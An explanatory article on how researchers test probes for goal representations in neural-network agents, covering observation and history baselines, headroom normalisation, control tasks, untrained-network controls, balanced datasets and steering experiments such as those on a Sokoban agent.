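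Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can also give results that are impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Under their assumptions, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's. But BERT failed to beat fastText in six of eleven languages, and in Turkish it scored 0.13 bits lower. The researchers attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. Likewise, if a probe on the raw observation beats a probe on the agent's activations by a point or two, the gap may reflect how well the probes were trained more than what the agent represents.

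A conditional gain shows only that the activations make something available to the probe that the observation does not, and this need not be a goal. In the four-object room, it is a memory of the bell, a past event. In the room with two lamps, adding the product ab to the observation would raise a linear probe's accuracy from 50% to 100%, although nothing in the activations came from memory.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

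A gain of two points means little if fifty were available and a lot if only three were. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October, proposes to measure every probe score against two reference points. The researcher first chooses some restricted information O, such as the current observation. The floor is the best possible prediction from O, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input X. For a numerical label, Garg measures both with R², the share of the label's variance that a prediction accounts for:

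floor = 1 − E[Var(Z | O)] / Var(Z)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Z | X)] / Var(Z)

The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categorical labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The floor is called that because a probe has to exceed it before its score is evidence of anything beyond O, but a bad probe can score below it. The ceiling follows from a version of the data-processing argument. The activations are a function of X, so any prediction from them is also a prediction from X and cannot beat the best prediction from X.

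In the original toy room, the pickaxe rule predicts the next visit 95 times in 100. Take the inventory as O, so that the floor is 95%, and suppose that the best prediction from everything the agent has received is right 99% of the time. The headroom is four points. A probe on the activations that scores 97% sounds excellent, but it recovers only

U = (97 − 95) / (99 − 95) = 0.5

or half of the headroom. Even this is a shaky estimate. With 1,000 independent test trips, chance alone gives a score near 95% a standard error of about 0.7 points, a sixth of the headroom. And if O also includes the positions of the agent and the objects, which explain some of the unusual trips, the floor might rise to 98%. The same probe would then be below it, with U = −1. Garg recommends reporting several nested baselines for this reason, each with more information than the last.

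Suppose the researcher now trains the agent in a different room, where a light flashes red or green at the start of each trip and the colour determines which object will earn a reward. After the flash, the current observation predicts the next visit only 50% of the time, while the full history predicts it 99% of the time. A probe on the activations that scores 85% recovers (85 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 71%, of the headroom. It is less accurate than the 97% probe, but it is much better evidence that the activations contain information that the current observation doesn't.

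Garg found differences like this in scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A probe on scGPT reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

### How headroom disappears

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways when the label depends on O and on a hidden variable H, here the colour of the flash. The first is weak target sensitivity, where the label hardly depends on H. If the agent went to the tree on nearly every trip whatever the colour, one could predict this without knowing the colour, and the floor would rise to the ceiling. The second is weak identification, where the input hardly reveals H. If the flash were so dim that red and green looked alike, the full history would not help much either, and the ceiling would fall to the floor.

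Each has its own upper bound:

headroom ≤ E[L² · Var(H | O)] / Var(Z)

headroom ≤ M² · I(S; H | O) / (2 · Var(Z))

In the first, L is the fastest rate at which the label can change as H changes, for a given O. In the second, M is the most the label can change over all values of H, and S is the evidence that the full input adds to O. Information is measured in nats, a unit slightly larger than a bit. Either L or the information in S can reduce the headroom to zero, however large the other is.

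The first problem is probably the main one for goal probes on ordinary play, since the observation already predicts most of what the activations could. A task that makes the goal depend on something out of view would help with this, but a larger network or a better probe would not.

Headroom also matters for comparing an agent's scores across situations. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. The networks had to infer how much the studies disagreed in order to weight each one correctly. Garg then probed the largest network for the total weight of the evidence. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the prediction errors of all but the smallest network rose 12- to 15-fold. But the share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, because the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor had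 risen only from 0.01 to 0.09. The representation still held most of the information that was available, so the lower R² doesn't show that it had broken down.

Conditional probing alone would have misled here. With linear probes throughout, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom fell in step from 0.62 to 0.33. Lower probe scores on a new game level would likewise be no proof that an agent had lost track of its goals. (The rise in prediction error remains partly unexplained, because Garg compared the network only with an estimator that knows the hidden amount of disagreement, and did not calculate the best error possible without that knowledge.)

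### Four published results against a floor from the text

Garg also went back to four well-known claims about what language models and similar networks represent. For three of them, the floor came from conventional classifiers and regressors that received only short runs of letters or words from the input text. For the fourth, about the board game Othello, it came from a summary of the moves. None of the floors used a language model. The table gives some of the results:

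| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | R² | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
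| Age of a chatbot's user | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places. (Where the table gives two scores, they are for the versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.) The spelling of a place's name alone predicts a surprising amount about where in the world it is, but the probes predict location much better. For places in New York City, the probes aren't clearly better than spelling. Names there often include a borough or a number, and we can't tell from the published scores whether the probes use an internal map of the city or clues like these.

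The wording of a statement sometimes predicts whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of statements. When probes train and test on statements that compare two numbers, the wording alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe on the model can barely do better. When the probes train on number comparisons and test on Spanish-English translations, the wording no longer helps, which leaves room for the probes to do better, and they still reach 97%.

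Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the user probes on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. Baseline accuracy was between 92% and 98% for all four attributes, and every probe that Chen and colleagues used to read the attributes scored within the baseline's margin of error. Garg points out that the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so these scores can't show whether the model represents its user. Similarly, a goal probe's accuracy can't show whether an agent represents its goal when the observation reveals that goal.

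The Othello result is the most directly relevant to what a tie can show. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves, represents the state of the board. A move in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour may no longer be that of the player who placed it. Garg's strongest baseline uses who placed each disc and when, but doesn't compute the flips. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations reaches 74%. Conditional probing also showed no benefit from the activations, since adding them to the placement information changed the accuracy by −0.001.

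Othello-GPT represents flips, though the usual reasoning would conclude that it doesn't. The representation became clear in 2023, when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. On these labels, a linear probe reaches 99% accuracy in Garg's replication and recovers 92% of the headroom, with a conditional gain of 0.18.

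The black-and-white probe failed for the same reason as the linear probe on the two lamps. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "theirs" when white is, so the colour of a disc is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe on the black-and-white labels does somewhat better, reaching 89% accuracy and 45% of the headroom. For the linear probe, both comparisons with a baseline came out at or below zero in this real network, even though the information was present in a slightly different form. A probe for an agent's goal could fail in the same way if, for example, its labels gave the target's compass direction but the agent encoded the direction relative to its own heading.

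### What headroom cannot settle

Outside artificial tasks, researchers have to estimate both the floor and the ceiling, and errors in either can make the probe's score too high. In the original toy room, if the true ceiling were 100% but the researcher's best model reached only 99%, the 97% probe would appear to recover 50% of the headroom instead of 40%. Underestimating the floor has the same effect. For three of the four published claims, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive U is too low. The text floors may also be too low, which would make U too high. Garg therefore treats these scores as approximate.

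For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The ceiling may be lower for predicting the next object an agent will touch, because that also depends on chance. Researchers who study an agent in a simulated game can estimate a limit by restarting the game many times from the same moment, with the agent's memory intact and fresh random numbers, and counting how often each object comes next. If the most common object comes next in 90% of restarts, averaged over many moments, no probe can be right more than 90% of the time. This limit may be above the true ceiling, because the restarts also preserve parts of the world that the agent hasn't seen, but using it can only make a positive U too low.

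None of these measures tests whether the agent uses the information, as Garg acknowledges. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise describes its claims as predictive rather than causal. It compares how well probes on a language-model agent's activations, and controls that use the surface text and other observable data, predict when the agent will need something from its memory. In the room with the flashing light, for example, a probe could recover all of the headroom from a trace of the colour that the agent's later layers ignore.

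## Which other controls does a goal probe need?

An observation baseline shows how much of a probe's score the current observation can explain. A probe can also score well because one answer is very common, because the label changes predictably during an episode, because probing any network with the same architecture would give as good a score, or because the probe has memorised its training data. Researchers have a separate control for each, and a probe can easily pass one and fail another.

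### Common answers and shuffled labels

The simplest control always guesses the most common class. Suppose the rock in the toy room is farther away than the tree, so the agent spends more time steps walking to it, and 80% of the recorded steps have the label "rock". A rule that always answers "rock" then scores 80% without using any input. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing, a task on which the most common answer is right 78.33% of the time. On a network with random weights, every probe scored exactly 78.33%. Comparing that score only with the 50% expected from a coin toss would have wrongly suggested that the network represented the answer.

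Another control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that randomly permutes the training labels and leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. If the new probe does as well as the original, the original score came from the balance of the labels or from the fitting procedure. Any real association between activations and labels is enough to pass this control, so a probe that only detects the pickaxe in the inventory would pass easily.

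It also matters whether the researcher shuffles the labels of single steps or of whole trips. Successive steps of one trip have nearly the same activations and the same label. If the researcher divides steps at random between training and test data, a probe can score well by memorising each trip's label. Shuffling the labels of single steps hides this problem, because neighbouring steps no longer share a label. Giving each trip another trip's labels, in both the training and test data, would expose it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels this way. On one of its tasks, the control probes scored 24%, the same as predicting the label from a step's position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

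### The time step

An agent that starts every episode empty-handed will go to the tree first and the rock second, so the time step alone predicts its next visit quite well. A control probe that receives only the time step can rule out the explanation that the activations merely encode how many steps have passed.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) shows that shuffled labels can be a poor substitute. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan and then carry out household tasks in a text-based environment. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and measured how much the model's activations changed. The change was about four times smaller at the second action after the plan than at the first, so anything that tracked the number of steps would predict it.

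One of their exploratory probes separated an early step from later ones with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) With shuffled labels it fell to 0.297, which they attributed to small samples. Passing this control didn't rule out that the probe was reading the step number, which the same layer encoded almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. Within a single step, the AUROC was only 0.588.

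Mehta and Datta's main test was fairer, because the probe predicted the size of the difference on tasks left out of its training. It reached an R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a baseline given only the step. The activations therefore contained information beyond the step count, although Mehta and Datta chose the layer using all the data and call the result exploratory.

Researchers can also control for time when they shuffle labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted whether the copy would produce the right answer. Since copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Mehrafarin and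 Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 with real labels and 0.552 with shuffled ones. For a goal probe, researchers could likewise shuffle labels among trips at the same time step.

### Earlier observations

A history baseline also receives past observations, to remove the advantage that memory gives the activations. The observations are either joined into one long list or fed one by one into a small network with its own memory.

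Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated houses. The agents' only inputs were their position, their heading and the goal's coordinates, yet they reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Although the agents had no collision sensor, a linear probe on their memory detected whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

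A probe on the current observation would probably do much worse, because one position doesn't show whether the agent has just moved. But two successive positions and the action between them should nearly always be enough to tell, so a two-step history baseline might come close to 98%. The result is good evidence that the agent remembers its last step, but not that it remembers anything earlier.

Other parts of the agent's behaviour do depend on a long memory. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the agent's memory from only the last k observations and let it continue. With k = 1 the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. A history baseline for a goal probe on this agent would need to include about the last 1,000 observations.

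Activations add no information to the agent's complete history, so an activation probe's failure to beat a baseline trained on that history isn't evidence against a goal representation. It makes more sense to train several baselines, on the last observation, the last two, the last ten and so on, and see how many observations they need to match the activation probe. If two are enough, the activation probe may be detecting something the agent has only just seen.

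A nonlinear probe on the current observation also rules out the possibility that the network has merely put visible information into a more convenient form, as in the room with two lamps.

The agent's next action can also reveal its goal. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that the next action was the easiest quantity for its linear probes to decode from a simulated drone's memory, because the agent chooses its actions from that memory. An agent about to step left is probably going to the object on its left. A goal probe on a late layer could therefore infer the goal from the action, so the observation baseline for that layer should also receive the chosen action.

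### An untrained copy of the network

A random network with a memory can compute useful combinations of its inputs and retain traces of past inputs. To measure these effects, researchers probe a copy of the network with its initial random weights. They should feed it the observations that the trained agent encountered, because an untrained agent would wander and see different things.

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) compares every probe with chance, class frequencies and the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. It describes the copy as a control for whatever a probe can read from the architecture and inputs alone. If a probe does no better on the trained network than on the copy, there is no reason to think that training created the information, though training may still have changed how the network uses it.

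A probe on an untrained copy of the network can score almost as well as a probe on the trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's two contextual layers. The probes scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. A probe on an untrained network that received the same word vectors scored 96.3%.

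### Control tasks and selectivity

One reason for such high scores is that most words usually have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify each word can score well just by memorising a tag for it. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can do this.

They gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for instance. There is no grammar to discover here, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

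selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are weak evidence about ELMo, because this probe can also memorise most of the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, but its accuracy on the real tags only to 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

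Selectivity also distinguished ELMo from the untrained network. The linear probe was almost equally accurate on the untrained network and ELMo's second contextual layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied much less on recognising words on ELMo than on the untrained network, and so must have used something ELMo had learned from context.

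To adapt the method to an agent, the researcher has to decide what takes the place of a word. In the toy room, the combination of the agent's square and its inventory works better than the inventory alone, which has only two states, so any probe can memorise a random label for each. A room with 100 squares has 200 of these combinations, and a coin toss assigns "tree" or "rock" to each. If a probe scores 95% on real visits and 55% on these random labels, it hasn't simply memorised what happens in each situation. But it may still be reading the pickaxe, a simple rule that needs no memorising, so the researcher needs an observation baseline even when selectivity is high.

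### Do random labels isolate the probe's own work?

Li and colleagues disputed the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, they reasoned, the probe should learn the task equally well from any network. They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights, using a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a method of their own. Their method trains a string of vectors that goes before the text and prompts the model itself to give the tag. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

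| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell sharply on the untrained network with all three methods, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The methods also ranked differently under the two controls. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the method itself. But on the untrained network it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the method contributes very little.

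The objection holds against the strongest claim made for control tasks, which is that only the probe itself can learn them. Hewitt and Liang make this claim in their abstract, but it is true only of the arbitrary link between word and tag. To use that link, the probe must first recognise the word, and some networks make words easier to recognise than others. Hewitt and Liang made this point themselves, and they explained the difference between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe could identify the word behind each vector.

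Selectivity is still useful for the narrower question of how well a probe could do on these activations by recognising the situation and memorising a label for it. Both studies found the nonlinear probe much less selective than the linear one on the same trained network. On the untrained network, the linear and nonlinear probes did only 2 to 3 points better on the real tags than on the random ones, so most of their performance probably came from memorising. Prompting is harder to interpret because it uses all of GPT-2 as part of the probe.

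### A task with a known hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) introduces tasks where, unlike in most games, we know exactly what the agent should keep track of at every step. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another as it reads symbols. In the simplest, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses the next symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the others. The agent receives a reward if the machine ends in the right state. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it has to work out the state and remember it.

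The state isn't a goal, but the question of whether training on reward produces a particular internal variable is the same. Allchin trained linear probes on the agents' activations to predict the state, and scored them by recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. This is the normalised headroom score with that accuracy as the floor. The ceiling is 1 because the history of symbols determines the state.

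Allchin put each episode entirely in either the training data or the test data. The method also includes a selectivity check modelled on Hewitt and Liang's, but Allchin reports selectivity figures only for a preliminary version with language models. The networks were also trained directly to predict the state, and they did so almost perfectly, which showed that they were capable of the task.

Recovery was much less successful in agents trained on reward. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five agents on each with PPO. In 103 of the automata, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so reading more symbols never erases the difference between two states. Average recovery was below 0.5 on 86 of these 103, and on 20 of the other 50. A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of these 106 automata, so the linear form of the original probe doesn't explain those failures.

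The comparison between the two groups needs some care because, when a machine can forget, its state may depend only on the last few symbols. A probe could then recover the state from information about recent observations alone. A baseline on the last few symbols would show how often this happened, but Allchin's comparisons for these automata don't include one.

Agents rarely found shortcuts that earned high reward without encoding the state. Of the 106 automata with low recovery, only 2 had an average success rate of at least 85% of the best possible. Agents could also encode the state and still perform badly. On a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe beat the majority guess by 62 points, but the agents achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

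Allchin also edited the activations along the direction for a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one that suited that state. A random direction of the same size served as the control. In seven agents trained with an extra objective that made them encode the state, the edit worked in 32% to 68% of cases, and random directions in 0% to 21%. Five other agents were trained on reward alone, on a task where the sequence had to end in 101. The edit worked in 4% to 47% of cases, against 4% to 7% for random directions, and exceeded the random level in three of the five agents. The state was readable on this task, so the probe alone could not show that some agents might hardly respond when it was edited.

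When an agent starts from a pretrained model, the untrained copy should be that pretrained model, because a copy with random weights would also lack everything the model had learned from text. In the version with language models, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B identified the state in one short task with 87% accuracy before any training on reward, where chance was about 14%. A high score after training would therefore not have shown anything about what the model had learned from the reward.

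### Breaking the link between situation and goal

Controls measure how much of a probe's score comes from the situation. A better experiment can prevent the situation from predicting the goal.

Take the room where a red or green flash determines which object earns a reward, and suppose the agent sometimes carries a pickaxe. In ordinary episodes, the flash usually picks the rock when the agent has a pickaxe and the tree when it doesn't. In a balanced set, the researcher chooses the flash and the inventory independently. Out of 100 trips:

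| | Ordinary: rock | Ordinary: tree | Balanced: rock | Balanced: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| No pickaxe | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

The inventory predicts the goal in 90% of ordinary trips and 50% of balanced ones. If a probe trained on ordinary trips relies on the inventory, its accuracy will fall from 90% to 50% on the balanced set. This drop shows that the probe learned to read the inventory, but the activations might also contain the goal, so the researcher should also train a new probe on balanced trips.

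Balancing the flashes may not balance what the agent does. If the agent has learned to ignore the flash and go by its inventory, it will still walk to the rock whenever it has a pickaxe, and the inventory will predict its next visit perfectly even in the balanced set. The researcher has to check that the agent follows the flash when it conflicts with the inventory.

Other features, such as the distance to each object, can also reveal the goal. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes models that process video, checks for this before running any model. Its software measures how well each irrelevant feature visible in the input predicts the label, and does not build the dataset if any of them predicts it too well.

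Suppose a probe scores 95% on the balanced trips. The inventory can't explain this score, but a trace of the flash's colour can, since the colour determines the goal. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) describes decoders for this kind of trace. The agent briefly saw an instruction naming a room colour and an object colour, and a separate decoder for each time step tried to recover the instruction from the agent's memory. Success would show that the agent remembers the instruction, but the agent might still not act on it.

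One way to distinguish a representation of the goal from a record of its cue is to give each goal several cues. If a red flash and a high tone both mean "rock", the researcher can train a probe on trips with flashes and test it on trips with tones. A record of the flash's colour wouldn't help the probe on trips with tones, so success would suggest that the agent has turned both cues into a common form. For agents that take instructions in words, researchers can change the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

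The agent's mistakes also help test a probe. Suppose the flash means "rock" but the agent walks to the tree. A probe that reads a memory of the flash will output "rock", while one that reads the agent's current goal should output "tree". A probe that outputs "tree" may still be reading only the direction of the agent's next step, so the best test uses steps where the routes to both objects begin the same way.

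### One agent, two alternating objectives

Another design keeps the situation the same and changes the reward. In a small independent project, a researcher trained an agent in a 4-by-4 grid with a blue key, a purple key, a key of a third colour, and a ball that moved at random. Training alternated between two kinds of short phase. In one, the agent got nearly 1 point for picking up the purple key and 0.1 for any other key. In the other, the blue key earned the higher reward. The agent lost a point for hitting the ball in either phase. The researcher saved a copy of the network at the end of each phase.

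After enough phases, the agent usually averaged between 0.9 and 0.95 points by the end of each one, whichever key was valuable. This happened with all ten random seeds, despite some temporary setbacks. At the start of training, the agent had needed more than a whole phase to reach 0.9 on either objective. It therefore wasn't relearning the game from scratch every time, and it must have kept something useful for both objectives after each switch.

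The researcher guessed that a separate part of the network represented the goal, and planned to find and edit it so that the agent would collect a key of a colour it had never trained on. The researcher had not yet probed or edited the network. The quick switches fit a goal representation, but they also fit two reflexes, "approach purple" and "approach blue", whose relative strength changes in each phase. In either case, the agent would keep skills such as avoiding the ball after the switch.

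Nothing in the agent's observation indicates which key is valuable, and the network has no memory. Each saved copy's objective is therefore fixed in its weights, so a probe on one copy has no change of goal to detect. A researcher could instead run a purple-phase copy and a blue-phase copy on the same recorded observations, and train a probe to tell from the activations which copy produced them. A baseline probe trained only on the observations would score exactly 50%, because both copies receive the same input.

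But this probe could succeed by detecting a difference that has nothing to do with keys, since any two copies differ somewhat after further training. Two purple-phase copies would serve as a control. If a probe separates them just as well, it isn't detecting the objective. A more convincing test would train the probe on copies from several early phases and try it on later ones. If it still distinguished purple from blue, it would have detected something that recurs each time the objective does.

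## How is steering with a probe direction tested, and where has it worked?

A goal probe can pass every control and still detect something the agent does not use, so researchers also test it by steering. Steering has worked well in the Sokoban agent and partly in an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. A related method, which trains the change to the activations instead of taking it from a probe, has worked in networks that imitate goal-directed behaviour.

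### The steps of a steering test

In the room with a tree, a rock, a bush and a well, the agent is heading for the tree. A researcher wants to send it to the rock by adding the rock vector from a linear probe.

The researcher first has to choose a layer. It makes sense to test every layer, because the one with the most accurate probe isn't always the best for steering. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with nine layers. Steering at layer 6 redirected a box much more often than steering at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Many networks keep separate activations for each square of a board or each word of a text, so the researcher must also choose which of these positions to add the vector to.

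Researchers next choose the strength, α, usually by trying several values. Too large a value pushes the activations outside the range that the later layers received in training. If researchers try many combinations of layer and strength, one may seem to work by luck. To guard against this, they can choose the settings on one set of episodes, measure success on another, and search just as thoroughly for good settings of the control vectors.

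The researcher can add the vector once or at every time step. If the agent goes to the rock when the vector is added at every step, it responds to the vector. If a single addition is enough, the agent must also have kept the new target, which is closer to what people mean by a goal. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran this stricter test on a network that predicts how two colliding objects move. They edited its 192 activations once to match a different velocity for one object, then let it predict the next 12 steps with no further input.

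Finally, the researcher decides in advance what the agent should do instead, such as touching the rock before any other object. The results then need several comparisons. These invented figures show where the agent goes on 100 trips in each condition:

| Vector added | Tree | Rock | Bush | Well | Nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, same size | 80 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
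| Rock | 15 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Well | 20 | 4 | 3 | 70 | 3 |

Without any vector, the agent hardly ever goes to the rock. The random vector disturbs it a little but doesn't send it anywhere in particular. The well vector is a wrong-goal control. If it had also sent the agent to the rock, the rock vector's effect would not be specific to the rock, and both vectors might just make the agent avoid the tree.

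Liu and Chen required their edits to beat no edit, a random edit and an edit for the wrong target. Their velocity edits passed, and the method also met their preregistered standard of working on two out of three newly trained networks. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity.

### Why the destination matters more than the reward

Reward alone would not show whether the rock vector had steered the agent or only damaged it. The agent starts empty-handed and needs the tree, so it would lose most of its reward under the rock vector. It would also lose most of its reward under a random vector ten times as large, or after almost any other serious damage.

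A vector is much less likely to make the agent go to the rock by accident, because the agent still has to find its way around the room, avoid obstacles and stop at one particular object. If the agent does this reliably, the vector has changed what the agent uses its skills for without damaging them.

This evidence is stronger when the agent has more alternatives. In a room with four objects, an agent diverted from the tree by a disturbance could end up at any of the other three. In the original room, which has only a tree and a rock, avoiding the tree more or less means reaching the rock, so a random vector might succeed quite often. The same problem affects some of the Sokoban results.

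### The Sokoban agent and its probes

Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of agent that has a memory and runs through its three layers three times before each move. They trained it on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels. DRC agents also solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for the first few steps. This suggests planning but could have other causes, so the team looked inside the network.

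One of the two labels they gave each square records how the agent will next step onto it. The other gives the direction in which the agent will push the next box off it. Both have five classes: up, down, left, right and "never". Because "never" is by far the most common, the team used the F1 score instead of accuracy. For each class, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and recall R is the share of the class's real cases that the probe finds:

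F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The smallest probes read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question, and have just 160 weights. Larger ones read a 3-by-3 patch around it. Averaging the published F1 scores over the five classes gives:

| Label | Patch | Layer 3 activations | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's route | 3 by 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
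| Boxes' routes | 1 square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Boxes' routes | 3 by 3 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The gap is large, but the single-square baseline is very easy to beat. Its only input is what its square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target, and it found none of the squares labelled "up", "down" or "left". The activations for a square can contain information from the rest of the board, because the network passes information between neighbouring squares and pools it across the whole board. Widening both inputs to a 3 by 3 patch roughly doubled the baseline's score and hardly changed the probe's. This suggests that the agent stores the labels square by square, but it also means that much of the original gap came from the baseline's limited input.

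### Did any baseline see the whole board?

The team also tried patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares. The baseline again gained much more than the activation probes did, though the exact scores appear only in a chart. Even the largest patch covers at most 49 of the board's 64 squares, and only 16 when centred on a corner.

A baseline did receive the whole board for one other label, the action that the agent will take between one and ten steps later. Probes on all of a layer's activations beat this baseline by only a small margin. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't store its plan as a list of moves. They attribute the small advantage to the routes, which give some information about future moves but often don't show which of several paths the agent will take first. If they had tested only this label, they might have concluded that the activations held little information about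 the agent's plan.

We therefore don't know how well a whole-board baseline would predict the routes. Whether a route is open depends on combinations of walls and boxes that a weighted sum can't capture, so a linear baseline would probably still do much worse than a probe on the agent's activations, which benefits from computation the agent has already done. A powerful nonlinear baseline might come close, since the whole board is visible and the puzzle contains no chance.

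Training appears to produce that computation. The team saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. The probe scores mostly rose early in training. Copies with better scores also tended to gain more from standing still, which would be expected if the routes were part of a planning process. But both measures could also rise because the agent was getting better at Sokoban, so the team turned to steering.

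### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. In the first, the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent takes the short option in both sets.

To change this, the researchers added two kinds of probe vector. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step of the episode, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They did not scale these vectors, and they repeated the test with five separately trained probes. As controls, they used vectors from five untrained probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size.

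An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. This table gives the average success rate and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the five probes, all in per cent:

| Layer | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
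| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better than the random vectors at every layer. They almost always worked for the agent's own route and worked less often for the box. At layer 3, however, their lead over the random vectors was slightly larger for the box (76.5 points) than for the route (71.0 points). The weakest result was for boxes at layer 1, where the random vectors succeeded more than half as often as the trained ones.

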